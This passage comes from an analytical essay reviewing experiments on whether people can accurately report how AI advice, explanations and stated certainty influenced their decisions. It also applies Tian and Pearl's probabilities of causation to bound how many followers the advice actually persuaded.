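Other warnings have worked. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a warning that ChatGPT was politically biased made it less persuasive in conversations about economic misconceptions. In the experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants diagnosed a disease from the colour of cells in tissue samples, and a warning that the AI could make mistakes reduced the bias they picked up from its recommendations. They could check a recommendation by looking at the cells, whereas someone whom an AI reassures about a quarrel has no similar way to check.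 This might explain why some warnings work better than others, but it doesn't explain why a warning about political bias reduced the effect of a conversation but not of autocomplete.

In all these experiments, people learned something about the AI, but they may accept that an assistant is biased and still assume that it did not change their own opinion. Wang and colleagues propose showing users afterwards which source changed their opinion. A researcher could test this by showing a random half of participants their ratings from before and after the AI summary, then letting everyone revise their final answer. If those who saw their ratings moved back towards their first rating more than the others did, noticing the influence would have helped to undo it.

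## Can people say which feature moved them?

A participant may correctly say that the AI changed her mind but be wrong about which feature of the advice changed it. To check her answer, a researcher has to vary a feature of the advice and then ask about that feature's influence. In the studies that come closest to this, researchers often ask a different question that sounds similar.

### Useful explanations and influential ones

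*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger, computer-based experiment that the same team ran before its eye-tracking study of physicians. Each of 86 intensive-care doctors reviewed 16 patient cases, the first four for practice. For each patient, the doctor chose a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor for the next hour. In some cases the doctor saw only the patient's data. In others the doctor also saw the doses that other doctors had given in similar cases, an AI system's suggested doses, or the AI's doses with an explanation. The explanation listed the five measurements that had counted most when the system classified the patient.

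Every doctor worked with all four formats, but on different patients. The researchers compared the doses that different doctors chose for the same patient.

| Added to the patient's data | Shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Shift in vasopressor (mcg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (p = 0.87) | 0.04 (p = 0.20) |
| AI's doses | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.01) |
| AI's doses with explanation | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

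The shift is the average distance from the doses doctors chose when they saw only the patient's data. It ignores direction, so some shift would appear even if nobody had read the advice. The AI's suggestions had a clear effect. The explanation had no detectable further effect, though it may have had one. With the 24 patients as the unit of analysis, the published spreads give a rough 95% interval for the explanation's effect on fluid, from 45 ml less to 35 ml more.

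After the last case, the doctors rated how useful the explanations had been. Their ratings did not correlate with how closely they had followed the doses that the AI explained. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that this casts doubt on using self-reports to assess explanations for clinical experts.

That goes further than the data allow, because an explanation can be useful without moving a doctor towards the advice. Several participants said the listed measurements seemed physiologically implausible. A doctor who noticed this and therefore kept to her own dose could fairly call the explanation useful, even though her dose was far from the AI's. Rollwagen and colleagues report that hospital staff valued explanations that changed neither how often they accepted suggestions nor how confident they were.

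Adherence here means how close the doctor's dose was to the AI's, which measures agreement rather than influence. To estimate how much the explanation influenced her, the researchers would have had to compare her doses with and without it. Twelve cases split evenly across four formats leave three different patients for each format, and she gave a single rating for all of them.

Noise like this shrinks a correlation:

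observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the behavioural measure)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that is not noise. Suppose the doctors know fairly well how far the explanations moved them, so that the true correlation between their perceived and actual influence is 0.6. If the reliability is 0.6 for the rating and 0.2 for the behavioural measure, the expected observed correlation is 0.6 × √(0.6 × 0.2), or about 0.21. A study of 86 people would detect a correlation of that size only about half the time.

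A correlation between doctors' ratings and the explanation's effect on them also requires that the effect vary from doctor to doctor. If the explanation moved hardly anyone, as the doses suggest, there was almost no such variation. In that case, the doctors as a group seem to have been fairly accurate in reporting that the explanations were not much use. On a scale from 1 to 5, trainees rated the explanations 2.2 for usefulness and senior doctors rated them 2.0.

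Trust ratings can be misread in the same way. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), 34 participants judged an AI's recommendations about code in three formats. They reported the most trust when they saw full explanations, but agreed with the AI most often when they saw its review feedback alone (89%, compared with 77% with full explanations and 67% with the bare recommendation). The researchers interpret this as a gap between perceived and behavioural trust. But full explanations may have given participants more to disagree with, while also making them trust the system more because it showed its reasoning. Participants who rated the system as trustworthy were not saying what had influenced their decisions, so the mismatch can't show that they were wrong about what influenced them.

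### What people say they used

A more direct approach is to ask people which information they based a decision on. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Show me the evidence*, asking 208 people after each of eight decisions. Participants saw a claim, an AI's verdict on whether it was true, and the AI's certainty as a percentage, and they could open two evidence documents. They then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research, and ticked the sources they had relied on. A random third also saw an explanation of the verdict, another third saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the rest saw a sentence that only restated the verdict and the certainty. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints this experiment.

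| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | Restatement only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict | 58% | 52% | 54% |
| Said they used the explanation | 61% | 59% | 34% |
| Said they used the evidence | 71% | 65% | 68% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

People with a real explanation said they had used it in about 60% of decisions, yet the type of explanation made no significant difference to how often they accepted the verdict (p = 0.16). Their reports could still be accurate, because they had said only that they used the explanation, not that it changed their answer. Explanations did change how people reached a decision, since far fewer of those who had one opened all the evidence (last row). They apparently let the explanation replace some of the reading, then accepted the verdict about as often as everyone else.

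The third row has limited value because the tick box records only whether someone used the evidence, not how much. Reported use barely varied, although people with explanations opened less of the evidence. Someone who reads one document out of two can still truthfully tick "evidence".

The evidence that people overlooked an influence seems stronger for the AI's certainty, but they may have named it often enough to account for its effect. Participants accepted 63% of the verdicts when the certainty was above 50% and 47% when it was below. They named certainty as a basis for only 31% of their decisions, about half as often as people with explanations named the explanation. But if certainty tipped the decision in 16% of cases, the difference between the two acceptance rates, participants named it more often than it changed their decision.

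The certainty score may not have swayed that many people, either. Each claim had a fixed certainty level, so the four high-certainty claims also differed from the four low-certainty ones in every other way. One high-certainty claim was that 86% of Americans support background checks for gun buyers, and exactly that figure appeared in the evidence. People might have readily accepted this verdict without seeing a certainty score. A cleaner test would show everyone the same claim and randomly vary the score.

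Warren and colleagues collected trust ratings at the end, and over the whole sample these correlated at 0.425 with how often people accepted the AI's verdicts. But within the three groups, the paper gives correlations of −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35. So people who trusted the AI more were apparently more likely to follow it in the sample as a whole, but less likely to follow it within each group.

Pooling can produce a positive correlation from groups that each show a negative one if one group both trusted the AI much more and accepted its verdicts much more than another. These groups were too similar for that. Average trust ran from 32.0 to 33.9 on a scale from 10 to 50, and acceptance from 52 to 58%. Differences that small contribute less than 0.01 to the pooled correlation, so at least one of the published results must be wrong.

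When groups have nearly equal averages, the pooled correlation should be close to the average of the separate ones, which here is −0.29. This exactly matches the paper's pooled correlation between trust and how often people said they used the *evidence*. The three negative figures are therefore most likely mislabeled and describe evidence use. A simple sign error fits less well, because the pooled figure would then be about 0.29 instead of 0.425. The raw data could confirm whether the figures are mislabeled. If they are, the results don't conflict, because people who trusted the AI more followed it more and, in each group, reported using the evidence less.

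Trust also correlated weakly (0.26) with reported use of the explanation, and both are self-reports. Even a much higher correlation between people's own ratings can reveal little about which feature moved them. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, had 285 people rate financial advice. They varied its style, its source label and the kind of decision, but kept the recommendation the same. Those three factors explained 10 to 15% of the variation in people's overall judgments of the advice. When the researchers added participants' own ratings, including how good the advice was and whether they would trust it, they could explain 83% of the variation in whether people would feel comfortable following it. But asking people whether they trust advice is nearly the same as asking whether they would follow it.

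### Urgency and effort

The most direct comparison of what people say moved them with what did comes from a study of when people want an AI's help, not whether they follow its advice. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people who handle email at work to imagine being a project manager. Participants saw two requests at a time, chose which one they would rather have an AI draft a reply to, and wrote down why. The 16 requests covered every combination of four features: urgent or not, much or little effort to answer, an important or less important sender, and a routine or novel task. Each person made 15 comparisons, for 750 in total.

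The researchers estimated how strongly people wanted help with each request using the Bradley–Terry model:

probability of choosing A over B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

A request with a strength of 3 would beat one with a strength of 1 in three out of four comparisons. Strength had a correlation of 0.60 with effort, 0.24 with both the sender's importance and routine tasks, and zero with urgency. Yet when participants ranked the four features at the end, they put urgency first on average. Lai and colleagues call this a "complete preference inversion".

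Participants ranked urgency only very slightly above effort, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18. If three people who had put urgency just above effort had swapped them, the two would have tied. The survey form also listed urgency first and effort second, which may have been enough to produce the gap. The question was how important each feature was to whether an email is "worth drafting", which participants could easily take to mean whether it deserves a reply, as urgent emails do.

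The behavioural results are less certain than 750 comparisons would suggest, because the correlations are calculated across only 16 requests. The rough 95% intervals are 0.1 to 0.8 for effort and −0.5 to 0.5 for urgency. Effort probably mattered, but urgency may have had a moderate effect in either direction.

The strengths also combine data from all 50 people. Suppose half of them want an AI's help with urgent requests because time is short, and the other half would rather handle urgent requests themselves. Urgency then matters to everyone, and everyone is right to say so, but the correlation across the group is zero. Fifteen comparisons per person are too few to tell whether this happened.

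Lai and colleagues do report one difference between people who are comfortable with AI and people who are not. Those who were uncomfortable all ranked urgency first and ranked effort at 3.25 on average, which was the opposite of what their choices showed. Those who were comfortable ranked the two features about equally. But an average of exactly 3.25 could come from a group of just four people, so this difference is weak evidence.

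### Reasons given at the time and afterwards

Participants cited urgency in 20.3% of the justifications they wrote after each choice, but 66% of participants mentioned it in their reflections at the end of the study. Lai and colleagues interpret this as massive over-reporting in hindsight. They suggest that urgent requests are easier to remember and that a deadline is a more respectable reason than wanting to avoid work.

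Both suggestions are plausible, but the two percentages count different things. The first is a share of 750 justifications, each about one choice, while the second is a share of 50 people, each summing up 15 choices. A participant who cited urgency in three of her 15 justifications did so only 20% of the time, yet she should mention it in her summary. If the early mentions had been spread randomly, about 97% of participants would have cited urgency at least once, so 66% is rather low by that standard.

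People also named more factors in response to the final question, 2.8 on average compared with one per justification. Lai and colleagues relate the increase to confabulation, but the answer box contained the example text "factor1, factor2, factor3", and people may have followed that example.

Urgency was also not clearly the most common reason people gave at the time. Two themes in the codebook concern effort: requests that are complex to answer (14.7%) and requests too simple to need AI (12.8%). Nearly every justification contained a single theme, so together these two account for about 27%, well ahead of urgency. The reasons people gave on the spot therefore point to effort, as their choices do.

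Memory may still distort reasons given later, as some of White's results on delayed reports suggested. A fair test would ask everyone the same question, but ask a random half after each choice and the rest at the end.

### Whether stated weights predict choices

To estimate the cost of relying on self-reports, Lai and colleagues predicted the 750 choices with three sets of weights.

| Weights | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Type | Choices predicted |
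|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Equal | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| Behavioural | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

The behavioural weights correctly predicted 27 more of the 750 choices than the stated weights did. But the researchers derived the behavioural weights from those same choices and report no test of them on new data, so some of this advantage comes from how they were derived. The best of the machine-learning models, which were tested on choices held back from training, predicted 60.5% correctly, significantly more than the stated weights did. People's choices are therefore probably a better guide than their stated weights, but by a little less than the difference in the table.

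The stated weights do not exactly match what participants stated, because the researchers converted the order of the average ranks into steps of ten percentage points. A gap of 0.12 in average rank therefore became 40% against 30%. If they had given four points for a first place and down to one for a last place, urgency would have had a weight of 29% and effort 28%. Those weights are much closer to equal, and would probably have predicted about as well as equal weights. The researchers also applied the same weights to everyone, so the results cannot show whether any individual knows which features she relies on.

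No set of weights predicted choices well. Always predicting the more common outcome would have been right 55.2% of the time, so the four features account for little of what people chose. Many participants wrote about other factors, such as whether the AI could handle the task (14.3%) or whether there was a template (10.1%). In their final reflections, 28% mentioned whether the necessary data were available. Lai and colleagues treat concerns about quality and a personal touch as professional-sounding reasons that did not drive choices. But they did not vary the need for either, so participants who gave these reasons may have been right.

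### Broad impressions and concrete features

People often explain their choices with words like "accurate" or "helpful", which describe things experimenters can't directly add or remove. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined what such answers correspond to, using a public dataset from late 2023. The 1,396 participants said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety, then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models, comparing up to four responses to the same prompt in each conversation.

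The researchers' measures of each quality included a feature of the response's text chosen to match it and other participants' perceptions of the model that wrote the response. People who cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to models that others saw as strong on it, but not to responses that scored higher on the text measure. Features the survey hadn't asked about, including length, formatting and the language of refusals, were at least as closely related to ratings as the text measures were.

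Someone who says she values factual answers may be right that she rewards what seems factual to her, without knowing what makes it seem so. If a longer response looks better informed, length affects her rating even if she honestly gives "it was more factual" as her reason. A designer who wants to predict the effect of shortening an answer needs to know that length contributed to her impression.

Length, however, counted for less in the ratings of participants who asked for shorter answers in open comments, and for more in the ratings of those who asked for longer ones. Requests for shorter answers predicted this even when they came from an earlier conversation. Participants' priorities among the seven qualities did not predict how they weighed length. So people can describe their response to a concrete feature if it occurs to them, but a questionnaire about broad qualities gives them no occasion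 to. Chen and colleagues did not vary length at random, though, and longer responses usually contain more information. Participants who wanted brevity also may not have noticed when length swayed their judgment, and rating a response is different from acting on it.

People may also list more features than they used. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) compares the features people called important with those a statistical model found important in their decisions. Participants who relied on very few features still reported relatively more of them as relevant. Their rankings of the features matched the model better than their lists of relevant ones did, so asking which feature mattered most may be safer than asking which ones mattered at all. This fits the study by Morris and colleagues, in which renters did well with labelled attributes that changed from one choice to the next.

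It is harder for people to say whether a feature moved them when they seldom think of it as a reason, or when it never changes in front of them. An AI summary of product reviews affected people's feelings more when they read it before the reviews, but each participant saw only one order for a given product and so had no comparison to learn from. Explanations fall somewhere in between. People can say whether they read an explanation and whether they liked it, but the doctors' ratings and the fact-checkers' ticks don't show whether people also know how far it moved them.

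None of these experiments put that question to people who had seen enough advice to answer it. A participant could work through a hundred recommendations in which the AI's stated certainty, the presence of an explanation, its length and its place on the screen all vary independently. She could then say how much each feature had influenced her, and a researcher could compare her answers with the weights inferred from her decisions. The features would have to include some that sound like foolish influences, such as place on the screen, because those are the ones Nisbett and Wilson expected people to misreport. Observers who saw the same recommendations and her decisions could answer the same questions about her, to show whether she knew anything that they could not work out.

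## Can any method explain one person's decision?

A participant may know that the AI's stated certainty usually sways her and still be wrong about whether it did when she misread a particular scan. An experiment can't settle that either, because nobody can observe her making the same decision both with and without the advice. Researchers have to estimate the missing decision from other people's decisions, which gives only an average.

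A researcher who compares averages can conclude that advice had no effect even when it changed everyone's answer. Suppose half of a group of forecasters would estimate 42 on their own and 58 after seeing the advice, while the other half would estimate 58 on their own and 42 after seeing it. The advice moves everyone's estimate by 16 points, but a researcher who shows it to a random half of the group will find an average of 50 both with and without it. The spread will also be the same, because 42 and 58 are equally common in both conditions.

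An average effect above zero also may not show whether a treatment helped a particular person. In *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators*, Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019) imagine a perfect trial in which a medicine raises the share of healthy children from one third to two thirds. Ann took the medicine and is healthy. The trial would produce the same results whether the medicine helps one child in three and harms nobody, or helps two in three and harms the rest. In the first case, the chance that it helped Ann is one half, since half of the healthy children who took it would have been healthy anyway. In the second, it certainly helped her.

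### How many followers the advice changed

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) works out what such results establish. It defines the "probability of necessity" as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. Among people who followed AI advice, this is the share who would have chosen differently without it.

In the earlier example, 60% of people choose option B when the AI recommends it and 35% choose it unaided. Both figures include people who would choose B either way. The 60% also includes people the advice persuaded, and the 35% also includes people the advice would put off. Subtracting 35 from 60 shows that the persuaded outnumber those put off by 25 in every 100 people, but not how many there are of each. All three rows below produce the same 60% and 35%.

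| Put off B | B either way | Persuaded | Never B | Share of followers persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 25 | 40 | 42% |
| 10 | 25 | 35 | 30 | 58% |
| 35 | 0 | 60 | 5 | 100% |

The first and last rows are the extremes, because no group can have fewer than zero members. With A for the share who choose B when advised and U for the share who choose it unaided, the general result is:

max(0, A − U) / A ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(A, 1 − U) / A

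The 100% in the last row is hard to believe, since everyone who would have chosen B without advice would have to reject it when the AI recommended it. The 42% is exact if the advice turned nobody away from B, an assumption that Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. This assumption is reasonable for a trusted adviser and riskier for an AI that some people resent.

The range is much narrower when the AI recommends something popular. If 70% would choose B unaided and 90% choose it when advised, the advice persuaded between 22% and 33% of the followers.

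Courts face the same problem when they decide whether a drug or a chemical harmed one person. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required the exposure to at least double the risk, which guarantees a probability of at least one half that the exposure was necessary for the harm. Advice that raises the share of people making a choice from 35% to 60% doesn't double it, so a researcher can't conclude that any given follower was more likely than not to have been persuaded.

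Real figures can be just as inconclusive. In the investment experiment by Rahman and colleagues, 59.2% of people changed their ranking after personalised arguments and 35.0% did so after generic ones. Of those who changed after personalised arguments, between 41% and 100% would have kept their ranking if the arguments had been generic. The researchers recorded everyone's ranking before the conversation, but that doesn't show what a person would have done after a different conversation.

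### Checking counterfactual reports against the range

These limits let researchers test counterfactual reports without knowing the truth about anyone in particular. In the main example, at least 42% of followers would have chosen otherwise without the advice. If only 20% say they would have, at least 22 in every 100 followers must be wrong. If 70% say so, the data can't refute them unless the researcher can show that the advice put nobody off, in which case 70% would be too high.

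The test needs a large sample. With 100 people in each group, the 95% interval for the 42% minimum runs from about 20% to 57%, so even a report rate of 20% would barely conflict with that minimum. With 400 in each group, the interval narrows to about 32% to 50%.

Krügel and colleagues' 2022 trolley experiment had no group without advice, so it allows only a modified version of the test. In the bridge dilemma, 63% approved of pushing the stranger after ChatGPT advised in favour and 25% after it advised against, according to figures repeated in their 2025 paper. By the formula, at least 60% of those who approved after advice in favour would have disapproved if they had read the opposite advice. But the researchers asked participants about having no advice, not the opposite advice.

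We can still calculate the minimum number of people the advice moved. If 40% would have approved unaided, the advice in favour moved at least 23 people in 100 and the advice against moved at least 15. If 50% would have approved, the figures are 13 and 25. Both pairs add up to 38, and no other unaided rate gives a smaller total. Averaged over the two groups, ChatGPT's advice therefore changed at least 19% of judgments. When the same advice came from a "moral advisor", 72% and 17% approved after reading it, so the minimum is 27.5%.

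Across conditions, 20% of participants said they would have judged differently without advice. This is close to the minimum share of people influenced by ChatGPT, so about the right number may have admitted an influence. But, as the reconstructed judgments suggested, most of them seem not to have been the people whom the advice moved. If they had been, reversing their judgments would have changed 63% and 25% to about 43% and 45%.

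This comparison is approximate, because the 20% may not apply to the bridge dilemma or to ChatGPT alone. If one kind of advice was easier to remember, excluding people who misidentified the adviser or the advice may also have left two groups that differed from the start.

A researcher who skips such a test can mistake willingness to admit influence for actual influence. Ikeda asked people in Japan what they would have chosen without the advice, and counted them as influenced if this differed from their actual choice. People who worry more about making wrong decisions were more often counted as influenced. They may be easier to sway, or they may just find it easier to imagine having chosen differently.

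### What narrows the range

Researchers can narrow the limits by measuring people's characteristics, as Kuroki (2012) shows in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*. Suppose that half of the people in the main example are novices, of whom 90% choose B when advised and 30% unaided. The other half are experts, of whom 30% choose B when advised and 40% unaided. The overall rates are still 60% and 35%, but the advice must have persuaded between 67% and 78% of the novices who followed it, and the range for all followers shrinks from 42–100% to 50–83%. Separating the groups also shows that the advice led some experts not to choose B, which was not visible in the overall rates.

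When people decide whether to consult the AI, records of ordinary use can also narrow the range. Suppose that half of 100 people ask for advice, and that 40 of those 50 choose B, while only 5 of the 50 who don't ask choose B. Suppose also that an experiment has shown that 35 in 100 would choose B if nobody could get advice. Then 30 of the 50 who asked would have chosen B anyway. Only 10 of those who asked chose something else, so at least 20 of these 30 must be among the 40 who asked and chose B. The advice therefore persuaded between 10 and 20 of the 40, or 25–50%. This calculation applies Tian and Pearl's formula for combining experimental and observational data, and it assumes that people who choose not to ask for advice would decide the same way if they couldn't get it.

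Tracing the steps of a decision adds only limited evidence about its cause. Dawid and colleagues consider a chain of events between cause and outcome. Every link is equally strong, the researcher knows each link's strength from experiments, and every step turns out as it should if the cause was at work. In Ann's case, even an endless chain of this kind raises the minimum probability only from 50% to 58%. By the same formula, the 42% for AI advice would rise to about 52%. The best possible chain, with links of unequal strength, would raise the AI advice figure to 65%.

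A recording of a doctor reading the recommendation, pausing and editing her dose is evidence that the advice changed the dose, but not proof, because she might have made the same edit after a second look at the chart. A recording can rule out the advice as the cause if it shows that she never opened the recommendation. Dawid and colleagues find that knowing when a cause works better or worse usually narrows the range for the probability that it produced an outcome more than knowing the steps between them. A researcher with a limited budget may therefore learn more from noting how experienced each doctor is than from buying eye-tracking glasses.

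### Recording a first judgment

Asking people for an answer before they see the advice seems to show what they would have decided without it, but that first answer may also anchor their final one. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. A randomly chosen group saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray, while the others had to make a provisional diagnosis first.

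Radiologists who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their diagnosis when it disagreed. They also rated the AI as less useful. The difference was minimal for critical or life-threatening findings, so a first judgment may interfere less when a mistake would be serious. With only 19 radiologists, the size of the effect is uncertain, and Fogliato and colleagues mention that an earlier experiment with laypeople detected no anchoring. Still, a radiologist who keeps her first diagnosis might have accepted the AI's if she had seen it straight away. Her recorded answer therefore shows only that the advice didn't change her mind in this workflow.

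A researcher can avoid this problem by collecting the unaided answer on another day. In Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, 51 high school students judged 50 knee X-rays for signs of arthritis twice, once with an AI classifier and once without. The sessions were 28 days apart and in random order, and the researchers found no sign that the first affected the second. In the AI session, students also gave an answer before seeing the AI's, so Baltay and colleagues could compare these first answers with those from the other session to check whether the AI session's procedure itself changed how well students performed.

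In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), radiologists read each case without the AI and then again with it within the same week. Because the order was not random, any change might be due to the AI, the second look or their memory of the first.

Even with a long gap and a random order, a person's two answers about the same image can differ because she is inconsistent. A panel of three radiology specialists and trainees considered 23 of Baltay and colleagues' 50 images too ambiguous to classify as healthy or arthritic. Suppose a student calls such an image arthritic 60% of the time, whatever the AI says. Her two answers will then differ in 48% of cases, so the AI will appear to have changed nearly half of her judgments even though it had no effect. Another session without the AI would show how often her answers change on their own.

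### Many decisions by the same person

Repeated trials let a researcher estimate how much advice influences one person in general, provided there are enough of them. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, 107 of the radiologists read 60 cases each, 15 with AI, 15 with a clinical history, 15 with both and 15 with neither. No radiologist saw the same case twice, so comparing one radiologist's readings across conditions also means comparing different patients. The first part of the city manager game by Liu and Sinchaisri had only two rounds with each combination of advisers, which is enough to compare advisers across the whole sample but hardly enough to describe any one player.

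Suppose a participant chooses the recommended option in 60% of cases with advice and in 35% of cases when the researcher withholds it. After 25 cases of each kind, the 95% confidence interval extends about 27 points either side of the estimated difference, which is more than the 25-point difference. After 100 of each, it still extends about 13 points either side.

If these are her true rates, the advice changed at least 42% of the decisions in which she followed it, and perhaps all of them, but the researcher still doesn't know whether it changed any particular one.

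The range narrows when her behaviour is predictable. If she chooses B in 5% of a certain kind of case unaided and in 95% when the AI recommends it, the advice was necessary for at least about 95% of the decisions in which she followed it. A researcher can then be fairly confident that it was necessary for any one of them, provided that the case is of the same kind as the others. So methods based on behaviour can explain one person's decision, but mostly when she would almost never have made it without the advice.

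### What a stated reason can add

The participant may know something that makes this case different from others. She may say that she had seen the same rash the day before, misread the AI's answer, or was about to change her mind when the advice appeared. An experimenter who doesn't know about the earlier rash can't vary it, and a record of her other decisions won't include it. This is the strongest reason to ask her about a single case, but it also makes her answer hard to check.

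A reason is easier to check if the person gives it in advance, so participants could write down how they intend to use the AI before the cases begin. Suppose some write that they will accept any recommendation with a stated certainty above 90%. When such advice appears, 95% of them choose the recommended option, compared with 20% when the researcher withholds it. The advice was therefore necessary for 79% to 84% of their decisions to follow it. Like the split between novices and experts, their stated policy identifies a group for whom the range is narrow.

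To judge whether the reason a person gives afterwards explains her decision, a researcher would need to know how accurate her reports usually are. Suppose the advice changed half of the decisions in which a participant followed it. If she says "the AI changed my mind" about 70% of those decisions and 20% of the others, her saying so raises the probability that it did from 50% to 78%. If she says so equally often in both cases, the probability stays at 50%, however sincere she is.

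Baltay and colleagues' design could provide a rough record of how accurately a student reports what she would have answered without the AI. After each decision with the AI, the researcher would ask her for that answer and compare it with her unaided answer from the other session. The sessions are 28 days apart, so she is unlikely to remember her answers to 50 similar X-rays. Her reports can't be expected to match her unaided answers perfectly, so they should be judged against how well a second set of unaided answers matches the first.

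Her reason for a particular decision is also more believable if its implications turn out to be true. If she says she followed the advice because the explanation mentioned a narrowed joint, she should follow advice less often in similar cases where the explanation doesn't mention it. If the log shows that she never opened the explanation, her reason is wrong. A reason that would fit any decision, such as "it seemed right", can't be tested in either of these ways, so they can't make it more believable.

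### One study for the rival views

A single experiment could combine these checks. Suppose 100 participants each judge 240 cases over several days. The AI gives no advice on 40 of the first 200 cases, chosen at random. For the other 160, the researchers independently randomise the AI's stated certainty, whether it gives an explanation, and where the recommendation appears on the screen.

After a random quarter of these decisions, participants write down their reason and say what they would have chosen without the AI. A random third of the participants answer these questions only at the end. Comparing their decisions with everyone else's would show whether being questioned changes how people use advice, including in later cases without questions.

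After the 200th case, participants state how much each feature counted. Observers who have seen the same cases and decisions then estimate these weights, as in the studies of home rental. They also guess the reason for each decision that a participant explained. Both groups earn a bonus for accuracy, so that observers don't try harder than participants.

The researchers use the last 40 cases as a test, predicting each decision from the participant's stated weights, from the observer's estimates and from the weights revealed by the first 200 cases. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, participants' stated weights should predict no better than observers' estimates. If Morris and colleagues' results carry over to advice, participants' stated weights should predict better, at least for certainty and explanations. Either side could accept that people fail to report the effect of screen position, so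 results for this feature would show how far self-knowledge extends rather than which side is right.

Some of the last cases could also test individual reasons. If a participant said she accepted a recommendation because of one detail in the explanation, she would get two new cases that closely resemble the old one, one without that detail and the other without the detail that the observer had named. If removing her own detail changes her decisions more often than removing the observer's, her reasons contain information about single decisions that her past choices didn't reveal. That result would be the best evidence for asking people to explain themselves in their own words. The test would work even for details the researchers hadn't anticipated.

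One person's results would remain imprecise. With 80 explained and 80 unexplained recommendations, the interval for the effect of explanations on her decisions would extend about 15 points either side of the estimate. The researchers would therefore need simulated participants with perfect self-knowledge, like those Cash and Oppenheimer used, to find the highest possible score. Participants would also see the advice vary far more than ordinary users do, so they would probably know better than those users what sways them.
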